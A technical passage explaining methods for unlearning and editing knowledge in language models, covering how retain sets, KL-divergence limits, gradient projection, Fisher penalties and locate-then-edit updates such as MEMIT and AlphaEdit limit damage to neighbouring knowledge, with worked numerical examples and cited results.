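They masked names and dates before comparing sentences. Each question in the last group had to be worded much like a forget question, and they chose questions with clearly different wording for the other groups.

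After gradient ascent, the average score fell by 51% on questions with the same structure, 43% on questions about people in the same profession and 42% on questions about linked people. Three other unlearning methods also lowered scores most on questions with the same structure. When Chang and Lee reworded the questions, gradient ascent still lowered scores more on that group than on questions with a different structure (56% against 49%), so the exact wording doesn't explain the gap. Questions with the same structure usually ask for the same kind of fact, such as a date of birth, so the edit may have damaged the model's knowledge of that kind of fact.

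The evidence from TOFU is weaker. Chang and Lee write that the pattern held there too, but their scores show smaller losses on questions with the same structure for three of the four methods and a tie for the fourth. Each group had only 34 questions.

They then used each group in turn as the retain set, with four unlearning methods and two retain losses, and adjusted every run to reach a similar level of forgetting. The table shows the share of the original score that remained, averaged over the methods and losses.

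| Retain set | Linked people | Same profession | Same structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 43% | 34% |
| Same profession | 42% | 41% | 37% |
| Linked people | 45% | 44% | 36% |
| Same structure | 46% | 48% | 47% |

Retaining questions about people in the same profession had almost no benefit on average, even for other questions about that profession. Retaining questions with the same structure worked best in every column.

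This advantage may be smaller than it appears. The paper doesn't describe separate training and test questions within each group, so the 47% may partly come from testing on questions used to train the edit. As in the two-dimensional example, that could hide damage to unseen neighbours. On the other two groups, the set with the same structure beat the next-best set by only one to four points, and it was also the largest set. Even with this set, the model kept less than half its original score.

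A developer can also leave the retain set as it is and show the most vulnerable examples more often. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu and colleagues call this adaptive neighbourhood sampling. They rank the retained examples by the distance of their representations from those of the forget set, then give each one a sampling weight of

$$w=1+\beta\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\text{rank}}{\alpha n}\right)$$

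before scaling the weights to add up to 1. Here $n$ is the size of the retain set, $\alpha$ is the share of it that counts as close, and $\beta$ is the greatest extra weight. With $\alpha=10\%$ and $\beta=3$, the closest examples appear nearly four times as often as distant ones, and the nearest tenth of the set receives about 22% of all presentations.

They tested this as the last of three additions to an unlearning method based on reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and learns from a reward. The target was again knowledge about real people. Adding the sampling raised the score on neighbouring facts from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another. Forgetting changed by half a point or less. In the second case, the two earlier additions had lowered the neighbour score from 71.9 to 65.3, so the sampling mostly repaired that damage.

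The ranking barely changed during training (the rank correlation was 0.998), so one pass through the retain set is enough to compute it. Setting $\alpha$ or $\beta$ too high weakened forgetting, perhaps because some of the closest examples depend on the same knowledge as the target.

These findings are consistent with Chang and Lee's. The damage follows the overlap between the model's vectors, which encode both the form and the subject of a question. A developer who picks neighbours by topic alone is guessing at that overlap, but could measure it directly from the model's activations.

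### Anchors taken from retained text

The methods above use retained examples to limit damage. RA² also uses them to choose where to move the activations of hazardous text. RMU makes those activations useless to later layers, which also use them when a harmless question follows the hazardous text. RA² tries to move them where later layers can still process them.

Ling and colleagues first collect activations from WikiText at one layer and choose 5,000 of them as anchors, picking ones that are far apart so that they cover the whole range of ordinary text. They keep updating the anchors from retained text during training. For each token of hazardous text with activation $u$, the method finds the three anchors $r_j$ closest in direction and gives them weights

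$$\alpha_j=\frac{e^{-d(u,r_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{-d(u,r_k)/\tau}},\qquad d(u,r)=1-\cos(u,r),$$

where the sum runs over those three anchors and $\tau$ controls how strongly the closest one dominates. The forget loss is $\sum_j\alpha_j(1-\cos(u,r_j))$, which turns the activation towards its nearest anchors. A separate retain loss keeps the activations of WikiText passages at the next layer close to their original values.

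Averaged over ten runs on Zephyr, RA² and RMU had almost the same MMLU scores (56.6 and 56.5) and removed similar amounts of hazardous biology knowledge. On MMLU questions that followed a hazardous question, RA² scored 42.2 and RMU 29.5, compared with 55.9 before the edit. On the same test with Qwen3-8B, RA² scored 50.6 and RMU 44.5, down from 73.0, which means that much of the damage remained even with RA²'s anchors.

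The direction of the change explains much of the difference. When Ling and colleagues pushed the activations at right angles to the anchors instead of towards them, the score after a hazardous question dropped from 44.6 to 24.0. Pushing directly away gave 25.9. MMLU, the usual test, stayed at about 57 throughout, so it would not have shown the effect.

The anchors also need to cover ordinary text finely. With 512 anchors instead of 5,000, the score after a hazardous question fell from 41.8 to 37.0, and MMLU again hardly changed. Drawing every token towards a weighted average of all the anchors raised average accuracy on the hazardous questions from 29.4% to 47.1%, which means the model forgot much less.

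Unlearning can also get this benefit without anchors. In one comparison, NPO without anchors scored 45.3 after a hazardous question, higher than RA² at 41.8, although its ordinary MMLU score was lower (54.2 against 56.6). Adding the anchors and the RA² retain loss to NPO raised its score after a hazardous question to 49.1 and its ordinary score to 57.3. Ling and colleagues don't report results for subjects such as virology, so it's unclear whether anchors drawn from general text protect knowledge close to the target or only protect unrelated answers from nearby hazardous words.

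### Unlearning without a retain set

A good retain set may be hard to build, and a poorly chosen one can bias the model. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) argue in *SHRED* that the forget set already contains much of what an edit needs to preserve. For example, in the sentence "Rajeev Majumdar was born on June 9, 1951", the date is private, but "was born on" is ordinary English that the model should keep.

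Their method separates the two by how predictable each token is. It selects the half of the tokens to which the original model gave the lowest probability, which tend to be names, dates and other specific information. It removes the memorised token from the model's output distribution at those positions and scales up the remaining probabilities. It leaves the original distribution unchanged at the other positions. The model is then trained to match these distributions with a single KL loss, so the predictable tokens serve as a retain set.

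On TOFU, this nearly eliminated recall of the forgotten authors, and the overall utility score rose from 0.63 to 0.66. But the model's probability for correct answers about the authors it should have kept fell from 0.99 to 0.74, while the retrained reference stayed at 0.99. The overall score rose because the probabilities for real authors and world facts increased from very low levels, from 0.07 to 0.25 and from 0.02 to 0.11 respectively. The score is a harmonic mean, so it rises more from a gain on a low component than it falls from an equal loss on a high one.

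The losses near the target were similar on real text. The score for news articles that the model should have remembered fell from 0.552 to 0.389, and the corresponding Harry Potter score fell from 0.669 to 0.519. In all three cases, the model lost roughly a quarter of the neighbouring knowledge. On TOFU, one method with a retain set kept the score for retained authors at 0.99, though it probably trained on the test questions.

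Hu and colleagues also point out that their method suits a specific list of documents better than a whole field. The forget texts in WMDP don't mention every concept that the exam tests, and the method can't demote a token that never appears in them. Likewise, ordinary words in a paper about a pathogen help preserve the model's English, but not the parts of introductory virology that the paper never mentions.

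More basically, no method can always match retraining if it has only the trained model and the forget set. Suppose a model stores only the median of its training data. The sets {1, 5, 6} and {4, 5, 9} both have a median of 5. If the 5 is deleted, retraining gives 3.5 for the first set and 6.5 for the second. A forget-only method is given the same model and the same deleted number in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which will be wrong by at least 1.5 in one of them. It could avoid this error only if the model had memorised more of its data.

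Other models need less of the retained data. If the model stores the mean of a known number of values, arithmetic removes one of them exactly. Least-squares regression lies in between. Exact deletion is possible if the developer keeps the matrix $\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$ as well as the weights and the deleted example, which are not enough by themselves. The matrix gives the edit the summary it needs of the retained data's coverage. It records how the training examples spread across directions, and its size doesn't depend on how many examples there were.

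This argument assumes that the goal is to match the retrained reference and the trained model does not already contain the missing information. Large language models memorise a great deal, so the argument doesn't prove that forget-only unlearning must fail for them. A developer working from a written specification also has a different goal. But the forget set still doesn't show which neighbouring knowledge the specification protects.

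### Size and coverage for a given edit

A few hundred varied examples seem to be enough to preserve general ability in models with up to about eight billion weights. These examples should make up a large share of training, and the retain loss should compare the edited model with the original one. Adding more general text is easy and lowers the risk of damage, especially for methods that use the text to work out which directions are safe to change.

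The evidence on close neighbours is clearer about which examples to choose than about how many. In the linear model, $n$ examples can protect at most $n$ independent directions, so a retain set has to grow with the variety of what the edit disturbs. Removing a field of biology should therefore take many more neighbours than removing one author. The 150 to 212 questions that Chang and Lee used for ten people were evidently too few, or had too little weight, to prevent serious damage.

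For the virology edit, a developer could start with 500 passages of general text and add several hundred questions from introductory virology, immunology and microbiology. Some should have the same format as the hazardous questions and test the same kinds of fact. The developer could then rank the questions by how close their activations are to those of the forget set, and present the closest ones more often. Presenting the closest tenth about twice as often as normal is a reasonable first setting. An expert would need to check the closest questions for hazardous content.

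The developer should also keep some neighbouring questions out of training and use them to choose $\lambda$. If accuracy on those questions stays low, the developer can repeat the edit with half the neighbours and the same number of presentations to help find out why. A further drop suggests the retain set is too small or too narrow. If accuracy doesn't change, more examples of the same kind probably won't help, and the developer should try a higher retain weight or look for neighbours of a different kind.

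## Limits on how far outputs and weights may move

The retain weight $\lambda$ puts a price on retain loss, but it doesn't set how much damage the edit does. In the linear model of the retain set, a forget loss that pushes with force $g$ moves the weights by $\delta=g/(2\lambda a)$, which raises the retain loss by

$$a\delta^2=\frac{g^2}{4\lambda^2a}.$$

With the same penalty coefficient, a forget loss that pushes twice as hard does four times the damage. A developer who wants to keep the damage below some maximum $\varepsilon$ therefore needs a different coefficient for each edit. With $a=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.04$, the right coefficient is 2.5 if $g=1$ and 5 if $g=2$.

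### Setting a maximum instead of a price

Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, solve the constrained form of the editing problem directly, with a single limit on the retain loss:

$$L_r(\theta)\le\varepsilon=(1+\alpha)L_r(\theta_0).$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, the retain loss may rise by at most 10%. To find the price that enforces this limit, they use the Lagrangian

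$$\mathcal L(\theta,\lambda)=L_f(\theta)+\lambda\,(L_r(\theta)-\varepsilon),\qquad\lambda\ge0.$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, minimising this over the weights is the ordinary penalty problem. Their primal-dual method alternates a gradient step on the weights with an update to the price,

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(L_r(\theta)-\varepsilon)\big),$$

which raises the price while the edit breaks the limit and lowers it otherwise.

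In the linear example, take $g=a=1$, a starting penalty coefficient of 1 and $\eta=10$, and let the weights settle after each change of the coefficient. The retain loss first rises by 0.25, which is 0.21 over the limit of 0.04, so the coefficient goes up to 3.1. The rise is then 0.026, which is under the limit, so the coefficient drops to 2.96 and keeps falling towards 2.5, where the rise equals the limit. If the retain loss stays under the limit even without a penalty, the coefficient reaches zero and the edit optimizes only for forgetting. A fixed penalty would keep pushing the retain loss down, even below its original value, which Entesari and colleagues warn can overfit the retain set.

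The theory guarantees that the right Lagrange multiplier solves the constrained problem if both losses are convex (bowl-shaped). They are not convex in a language model's weights, so the alternating updates may stop outside the limit, and the developer has to check the final loss.

The experiments gave mixed results. When Llama-3.2-3B was made to forget 20 of TOFU's authors, its overall utility score rose from 0.660 to 0.680, and its forgetting score was 0.914, well above the retrained reference's 0.694. On MUSE's news articles, though, Llama-2-7B's score on the articles it should have kept fell from 0.555 to 0.397, the lowest of the five methods tested. Gradient ascent with an ordinary retain loss scored 0.482, although it forgot slightly less. The drop may have happened because the constraint limits the average prediction loss on retained text, while the score depends on answers to questions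 about that text. The other methods also all used a retain weight of 1 without tuning, and the constrained method had its own forget loss, so the comparison can't show how much the constraint itself contributed.

A developer can also require a certain amount of forgetting and minimise how far the model's outputs move. *Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) does this by minimising the KL divergence from the original model. The paper proves that penalising constraint violations with the right multipliers solves this problem, even though the constraints aren't convex. It does not prove that the training algorithm finds those multipliers, and its experiments cover only image generators.

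### Removing the harmful part of an unlearning step

Gradient correction acts on each training step instead of on the total. Let $g_f$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the forget and retain losses. A small step $-\eta g_f$ changes the retain loss by about $-\eta\, g_f\cdot g_r$, so the loss rises when the two gradients point in conflicting directions, with $g_f\cdot g_r<0$. In that case the correction subtracts the conflicting part:

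$$\tilde g_f=g_f-\frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r.$$

For example, let $g_r=(1,0)$ and $g_f=(-0.6,0.8)$. An uncorrected step of size 0.1 raises the retain loss by about 0.06. The corrected gradient is $(0,0.8)$, which leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order but makes only 64% as much progress on forgetting. If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the corrected gradient is zero. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) similarly proves that along any single direction of a weight matrix where the two gradients conflict, a small enough step that improves one loss must worsen the other.

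*PURGE* (2026) traces the rule to A-GEM, a continual-learning method that protects old tasks in the same way. *GRU* (2025) applied gradient correction to unlearning in language models. In *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026), Xiao, Li and colleagues correct each module of the network separately. They also propose SAGO, which works on each weight separately. It uses the forget gradient where the two gradients have the same sign and the retain gradient where the signs differ, so no weight moves against the retain gradient.

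Both corrections were tested on SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't need the original model's probabilities, combined with ordinary training on retained text. One edit removed knowledge of hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B, and another removed knowledge of 50 famous people from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last two columns show word overlap with the right answers.

| Method | Hazardous biology | MMLU | Forgotten people | Neighbouring facts |
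|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 64.4 | 59.8 | 83.2 | 85.1 |
| No correction | 26.1 | 26.7 | 9.0 | 44.9 |
| Projection | 28.7 | 56.4 | 13.3 | 53.5 |
| SAGO | 28.2 | 57.4 | 12.9 | 56.9 |

The corrections restored nearly all of the MMLU score and reduced forgetting only slightly. They helped much less with neighbouring facts, whose score stayed a third below the original even with SAGO. The MMLU gain may be partly due to a weak baseline, because Xiao and colleagues never weighted the retain loss more than ten times as heavily as the forget loss. A heavier weight might have recovered part of the score without any correction.

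The correction protects neighbours poorly partly because it relies on an average. The retain gradient comes from a small batch of retained text, so the correction protects only the average loss on that batch. A step can still harm one example in the batch if it helps another, and it can harm any neighbour that overlaps little with the batch.

PURGE describes each projected step as guaranteed not to increase the retain loss, but this is only true to first order. After the projection removes the first-order change, the remaining change depends mainly on the curvature of the retain loss. Near a minimum, the loss curves upwards in every direction, so many small increases can add up. Adding a step along the retain gradient, as Xiao and colleagues do, can offset these increases. *MAAT* (2026) instead combines the projection with a KL penalty on retained data, which limits the accumulated change.

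### What a limit on KL divergence guarantees

A limit on KL divergence restricts the model's outputs directly. Let $p$ and $q$ be the original and edited models' distributions over answers to one prompt, and let $A$ be any set of answers, such as all refusals. Pinsker's inequality states that

$$|p(A)-q(A)|\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)}.$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. A divergence of 0.02 nats allows a probability to change by at most $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$, so a model that refused a request 95% of the time must still refuse it at least 85% of the time.

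The proof is short. Sorting the answers into two groups, those in $A$ and the rest, can't increase the KL divergence, so it is enough to compare two probabilities, $a=p(A)$ and $b=q(A)$. Their divergence is

$$k(a,b)=a\log\frac ab+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

The difference $k(a,b)-2(a-b)^2$ is zero at $b=a$, and its derivative with respect to $b$ is

$$(b-a)\left(\frac{1}{b(1-b)}-4\right).$$

Since $b(1-b)$ is at most $1/4$, the second bracket is never negative. The difference therefore never decreases as $b$ moves away from $a$ in either direction, so $k(a,b)\ge2(a-b)^2$, and rearranging gives the inequality.

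The bound applies to complete answers, but training code often reports KL per token. The divergence of a complete answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, obtain a bound that weakens with length. If $\bar K$ is the average divergence per token on an old task, measured on text the old model writes, and answers have up to $H$ tokens, then accuracy on that task changes by at most

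$$\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar K}.$$

For 100-token answers, limiting the change in accuracy to 0.1 requires $\bar K=0.0002$ nats per token. At 0.02 nats per token, the bound is 1, which allows any change in accuracy.

A limit on the average KL divergence over prompts can still allow a large change on a rare prompt. Suppose the divergence is 20 nats on one prompt in a thousand and zero on the rest. The average is then 0.02 nats, and the average change in probability is below 0.1. On the rare prompt, however, a model that always refused could now refuse about twice in a billion attempts. The average guarantees only that at most 4% of prompts have a change in probability of 0.5 or more, because each such change requires at least 0.5 nats. Even this guarantee requires knowing the true average. A random sample of 300 prompts would miss the one-in-a-thousand case 74% of the time and show no change.

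Pinsker's inequality holds for KL in either direction, but the direction affects which changes a KL penalty discourages most. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert q)$, mainly penalises the edited model for dropping answers that the original often gave. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p)$, heavily penalises answers that the original model almost never gave. Reverse KL is therefore more sensitive to new bad behaviour. For example, if an edit raises the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to 5%, the forward divergence is about 0.05 nats and the reverse is about 0.49.

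### From outputs to weights

Measuring KL on old behaviour requires old prompts, which a developer may not have. Near the original weights $\theta_0$, a quadratic formula can replace them. Let $K(\theta)$ be the average forward KL over the old prompts and $\Delta=\theta-\theta_0$ the change in weights. Expanding the edited model's log-probabilities around $\theta_0$ gives

$$K(\theta)=-\mathbb E[\nabla\log\pi]\cdot\Delta-\tfrac12\Delta^\top\mathbb E[\nabla^2\log\pi]\,\Delta+\dots,$$

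where the averages run over old prompts and the original model's own answers. The first term is zero because probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes cancel. For the same reason, $-\mathbb E[\nabla^2\log\pi]$ equals the Fisher information matrix

$$F=\mathbb E\big[\nabla\log\pi\,\nabla\log\pi^\top\big],$$

and therefore

$$K(\theta)\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\Delta.$$

A model whose only weight is the logit of a yes-or-no answer provides a simple check. Its Fisher information is $p(1-p)$, or 0.25 when the two answers are equally likely. Moving the logit by 0.4 should therefore produce a KL divergence of $\tfrac12\times0.25\times0.16=0.02$ nats, and the exact figure is 0.0199. The probability moves from 50% to 59.9%, which is almost the largest change that Pinsker's inequality allows for that divergence.

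Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced for continual learning in 2017, turns this expansion into a penalty. After a network learns one task, EWC estimates how much each weight matters to it, then trains on the next task with the loss

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac\lambda2\sum_kF_{kk}\,(\theta_k-\theta_{0,k})^2.$$

Weights with high Fisher information become stiff and the others remain free to move. The developer needs old data only once, to estimate $F_{kk}$.

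EWC keeps only the diagonal of $F$, which omits interactions between weights, because the full matrix for seven billion weights would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. If an output depends only on the sum of 1,000 weights, increasing them all by the same amount does 1,000 times as much damage as the diagonal formula predicts. EWC also penalizes changes that cancel out, even though they do no damage.

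The quadratic approximation can also fail badly where the model is most confident. If a one-weight model refuses a request with probability 99.9%, the Fisher information is only about 0.001. If the logit is then lowered by 8, the approximation estimates the divergence at 0.03 nats, but the true divergence is 1.37 nats and the refusal rate drops to 25%. Because a confident refusal adds almost nothing to the Fisher estimate, EWC may leave the weights that produce it nearly unprotected.

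Luo and colleagues avoid computing the Fisher information by protecting the weights that moved most while the model learned earlier tasks. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, on five tasks in sequence. Average accuracy at the end was 55.9% with no protection. A quadratic penalty on changes to the chosen weights raised it only to 57.4%, while a penalty on the absolute size of each change raised it to 67.3%. They attribute the gap to squaring, which barely penalizes small changes and so allows many of them. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights barely helped.

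### Does KL on the new task predict forgetting?

All the bounds above require measuring KL on old behaviour. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that KL measured only on the new task can also predict forgetting. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains on a fixed set of example answers, with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and training reinforces those that score well.

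In their most detailed test, they pretrained a small image network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different output distributions solved the task equally well. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure explained.

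| Measure of change | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 96% |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 93% |
| Weight change weighted by Fisher information | 58% |
| Change in activations | 55% |
| Total absolute weight change | 34% |

The Fisher-weighted measure did much worse than KL even though the researchers computed it on inputs from the old task. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, forward KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Lambert's textbook quotes the 96% figure without mentioning that it comes from the small image network.

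*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also found that RL causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was only 0.52. A straight-line fit with that correlation explains about 27% of the variation in forgetting, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve.

Part of the disagreement comes from mixing tasks. The 0.52 correlation pools 18 training runs across two small models, three training methods and three tasks. KL divergence reached 1,255 nats on an arithmetic game but never exceeded 49 on MMLU, where the worst forgetting happened. Within individual tasks, the correlations are 0.75, 0.90 and 0.90, but each rests on only six runs, and most of the pattern comes from the gap between RL and the other two methods. When Chen and colleagues trained the same model on the same task with two kinds of supervised data,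 the run with the larger KL showed less forgetting in four of six cases. KL on the new task therefore separates methods that cause little forgetting from those that cause a lot, but it ranks similar runs poorly and can't be compared across tasks.

No theorem explains why limiting KL divergence should reduce forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes this link in its proofs. Luo and colleagues argue that KL on a new task is a good proxy for KL on old tasks only if the tasks are similar. In their experiments, adding a KL penalty on the current task slowed learning and did not reliably reduce forgetting.

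### Why training on a model's own answers keeps KL small

RL is on-policy, which means that the model trains on answers it has just generated. Suppose the original model $\pi_0$ answers a question correctly with probability $s$. Sampling its answers and keeping the correct ones produces a distribution $q^*$ with

$$\mathrm{KL}(q^*\Vert\pi_0)=\log\frac1s.$$

Any other distribution $q$ that gives only correct answers is further away, because

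$$\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert\pi_0)=\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert q^*)+\log\frac1s.$$

Suppose the original model gives two correct answers with probabilities of 40% and 10%, and is otherwise wrong. Keeping only the correct answers and rescaling their probabilities gives 80% and 20%, a divergence of 0.69 nats from the original. Training on supervised examples that always use the second answer moves the model 2.30 nats away, but makes it no more accurate than the 80/20 model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL converges to the closest solution, but their proof assumes, among other conditions, that the family of possible models is convex, which is not true of neural networks.

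Their experiments support the idea that the choice of answers matters more than the algorithm. In the digit test, they worked out which correct labels were closest to the original model's outputs, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. Chen and colleagues likewise found that removing the explicit KL penalty from RL made little difference in nearly all their tests.

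Yet Chen and colleagues also found that a nearby target is not enough to prevent forgetting. After supervised training on correct answers it had generated before training, which are samples from $q^*$, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct still ended 39 nats from where it started on MMLU and lost 34.6 points on other tasks. Generating fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of the forgetting in the models they tested this way. Training too long or too fast on a fixed set of answers can evidently move a model well past the distribution that produced them.

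### The learning rate as a rival explanation

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, tested the role of on-policy data more directly. They trained Llama-3.2-1B to imitate a larger model's probabilities and separately varied which model wrote the text, the direction of KL in the loss, and the learning rate. Average scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at a rate five times higher. Which model wrote the text made little difference. With forward KL, the student learned the new task equally well at both rates, even though it forgot more at the higher one.

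*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning causes far less forgetting than people think, noting that some earlier studies used one fixed training recipe or chose the learning rate by performance on the new task alone. This criticism doesn't invalidate the earlier results, because Shenfeld and colleagues compared the best trade-offs from dozens of settings for each method, and Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but left supervised training short of RL on the new task. Imitating a larger model's full probabilities is also an easier form of supervision than copying single answers, since each token provides much more information and less noise. The learning rate probably explains a good part of the gap between RL and supervised fine-tuning, but how much is unsettled.

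Models trained with RL still forget. Luo and colleagues trained models on five tasks in sequence. With a standard RL method, the average score fell from 59.3%, measured on each task just after learning it, to 48.5% after all five. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%.

For a targeted edit, the easiest of these precautions is to lower the learning rate until the edit only just succeeds. On-policy training works better when the model already produces the desired output fairly often. A model that already refuses a type of request 30% of the time needs to move only 1.2 nats to refuse always. If a model gives a new fact as its answer once in a million attempts, the closest solution is 13.8 nats away, and RL would almost never sample a correct answer to reinforce. The KL limit for an edit has to apply to neighbours and old behaviour rather than to the target examples, because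 the developer wants the outputs on those examples to change.

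## Fact edits that protect chosen directions in the weights

A limit on average KL divergence can still allow a large change on a rare prompt. Stricter protection is possible for edits to single facts, because they usually change only a few weight matrices. A matrix acts linearly on its inputs, so a developer can calculate which inputs a change will affect.

### A layer as a table of keys and values

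Each layer of a transformer, the network design behind most language models, contains a block that processes each token separately. The block multiplies the token's activation by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, $W$. Locate-then-edit methods change $W$. They treat its input vector $k$ as a key that encodes a subject, such as Michael Jordan, and its output $v=Wk$ as a value that encodes facts about that subject, such as the sport he played. Later layers use the value to produce an answer.

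Unlike a real table, $W$ has no separate row for each subject. A key halfway between two others gets a value halfway between theirs, so changing the value for one key also changes the values for most keys that overlap with it.

This picture is simplified. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* that models recall a fact in several stages, and that the layer an editor changes may not be the one that stores the fact.

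### The least-squares edit

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, derive the MEMIT update from this picture. Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys the layer already handles and the columns of $V_0$ their values. They assume that training left $W$ as the best least-squares fit to those pairs, which means that

$$WK_0K_0^\top=V_0K_0^\top.$$

The edit adds new keys $K_1$ with target values $V_1$. MEMIT looks for the change $\Delta$ that minimises

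$$\lVert(W+\Delta)K_0-V_0\rVert^2+\lVert(W+\Delta)K_1-V_1\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises damage to old values, and the second penalises edits that miss their target. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$(W+\Delta)(K_0K_0^\top+K_1K_1^\top)=V_0K_0^\top+V_1K_1^\top.$$

Subtracting the first equation cancels the old values and leaves

$$\Delta=RK_1^\top(C_0+K_1K_1^\top)^{-1},\qquad R=V_1-WK_1,\quad C_0=K_0K_0^\top.$$

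$R$ is the change that the edit needs at each new key. The developer needs only $C_0$, which measures how strongly the old keys point along each direction, and not the old values themselves. Nobody has a list of the keys a model uses, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C_0$ as $\lambda\,\mathbb E[kk^\top]$ from a sample of inputs to the layer, typically with $\lambda=15{,}000$. A larger $\lambda$ protects the old values more but weakens the edit.

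A separate search by gradient descent finds each target value, the activation that makes the new answer most likely. MEMIT then spreads the required change over several layers. ROME has the same objective for a single fact but requires the edited key to produce its new value exactly, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains.

For a single edit at one layer, both formulas imply the same pattern of side effects. The change at another key $q$, as a share of the change at the edited key $k_1$, is

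$$\frac{k_1^\top C_0^{-1}q}{k_1^\top C_0^{-1}k_1}.$$

This overlap gives less weight to directions common in ordinary text. Verma and colleagues calculated it in Llama-3.1-8B for the same facts in different languages. For ROME edits made in English, the share reaching the German version peaked at about 0.4, while the share reaching Hindi or Urdu stayed below 0.08. A low share is a failure for translations, because the edit should carry over to them, but it is what a developer wants for neighbouring facts that should stay the same.

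Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 real facts into GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. The edited model recalled 96.7% of them, and its accuracy on randomly chosen unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 26.6%. When ROME made the same edits one by one, accuracy on the unrelated facts fell to 0.9%. This test hardly measures damage to facts close to the edited ones, because randomly chosen facts are mostly far from them.

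### The price of exact protection

An example with two keys shows the drawback of protecting a neighbour completely. The protected key is $(1,0)$ and the edited key is $(0.6,0.8)$, so their overlap is 0.6. The layer has a single output, which the edit should raise by 1 at the edited key.

The smallest change in the weights that does this is $(0.6,0.8)$, which has length 1, but it also raises the output at the protected key by 0.6. To keep that output unchanged, the edit must leave the first weight alone and change the second by $1/0.8=1.25$. The protected update is therefore 1.25 times as large as the smallest unprotected one.

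For two keys of length 1 with overlap $c$, the factor is $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$. The table also shows the effect on a third key, $(0,1)$, at right angles to the protected key.

| Overlap | Size of the protected update | Change at the third key without protection | Change at the third key with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 0.44 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 7.09 | 0.14 | 7.09 |

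At an overlap of 0.99, protecting the close neighbour moves the third key seven times as far as the intended edit, and fifty times as far as an unprotected edit would. Exact protection has shifted the damage elsewhere, and how much that matters depends on whether real inputs use the direction that now carries the edit.

MEMIT would also give $(0,1.25)$ in this example, because it can fully satisfy both of its terms when there is only one protected key. It has to compromise when the protected keys use every direction. Suppose $C_0$ has the value 9 for the first direction and 1 for the second. ROME's formula, which ensures that the edit fully succeeds, then gives an update of about $(0.10,1.18)$. The output at $(1,0)$ moves by 0.10 instead of 0.6, so a developer who can tolerate that small change gets most of the protection with a smaller update than the exact one.

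### AlphaEdit and its guarantee

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replace MEMIT's penalty on old keys with exact protection. They compute a projector $P$, a matrix that keeps only the part of a vector at right angles to every protected key. Those directions form the null space. Since $PK_0=0$, an update of the form $\Delta P$ satisfies

$$(W+\Delta P)K_0=WK_0.$$

AlphaEdit then minimises

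$$\lVert(W+\Delta P)K_1-V_1\rVert^2+\lVert\Delta P\rVert^2+\lVert\Delta PK_p\rVert^2,$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits. The solution is

$$\Delta P=RK_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P+K_1K_1^\top P+I)^{-1}.$$

If $PK_0$ is exactly zero, the layer's output stays the same for every protected key and any weighted sum of protected keys, however large the update is. This guarantee doesn't cover earlier edits, because the objective only penalises changes to them.

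The guarantee applies to individual vectors, and a question sends one vector per token through each edited matrix. If all of those vectors are protected keys or weighted sums of them, the first edited layer produces the same output as before the edit, so the next one receives the same input, and the final answer doesn't change. But if even one token produces a vector outside that set, the output for that token can change, and attention can pass the change on to other tokens. Later layers may then receive unprotected vectors.

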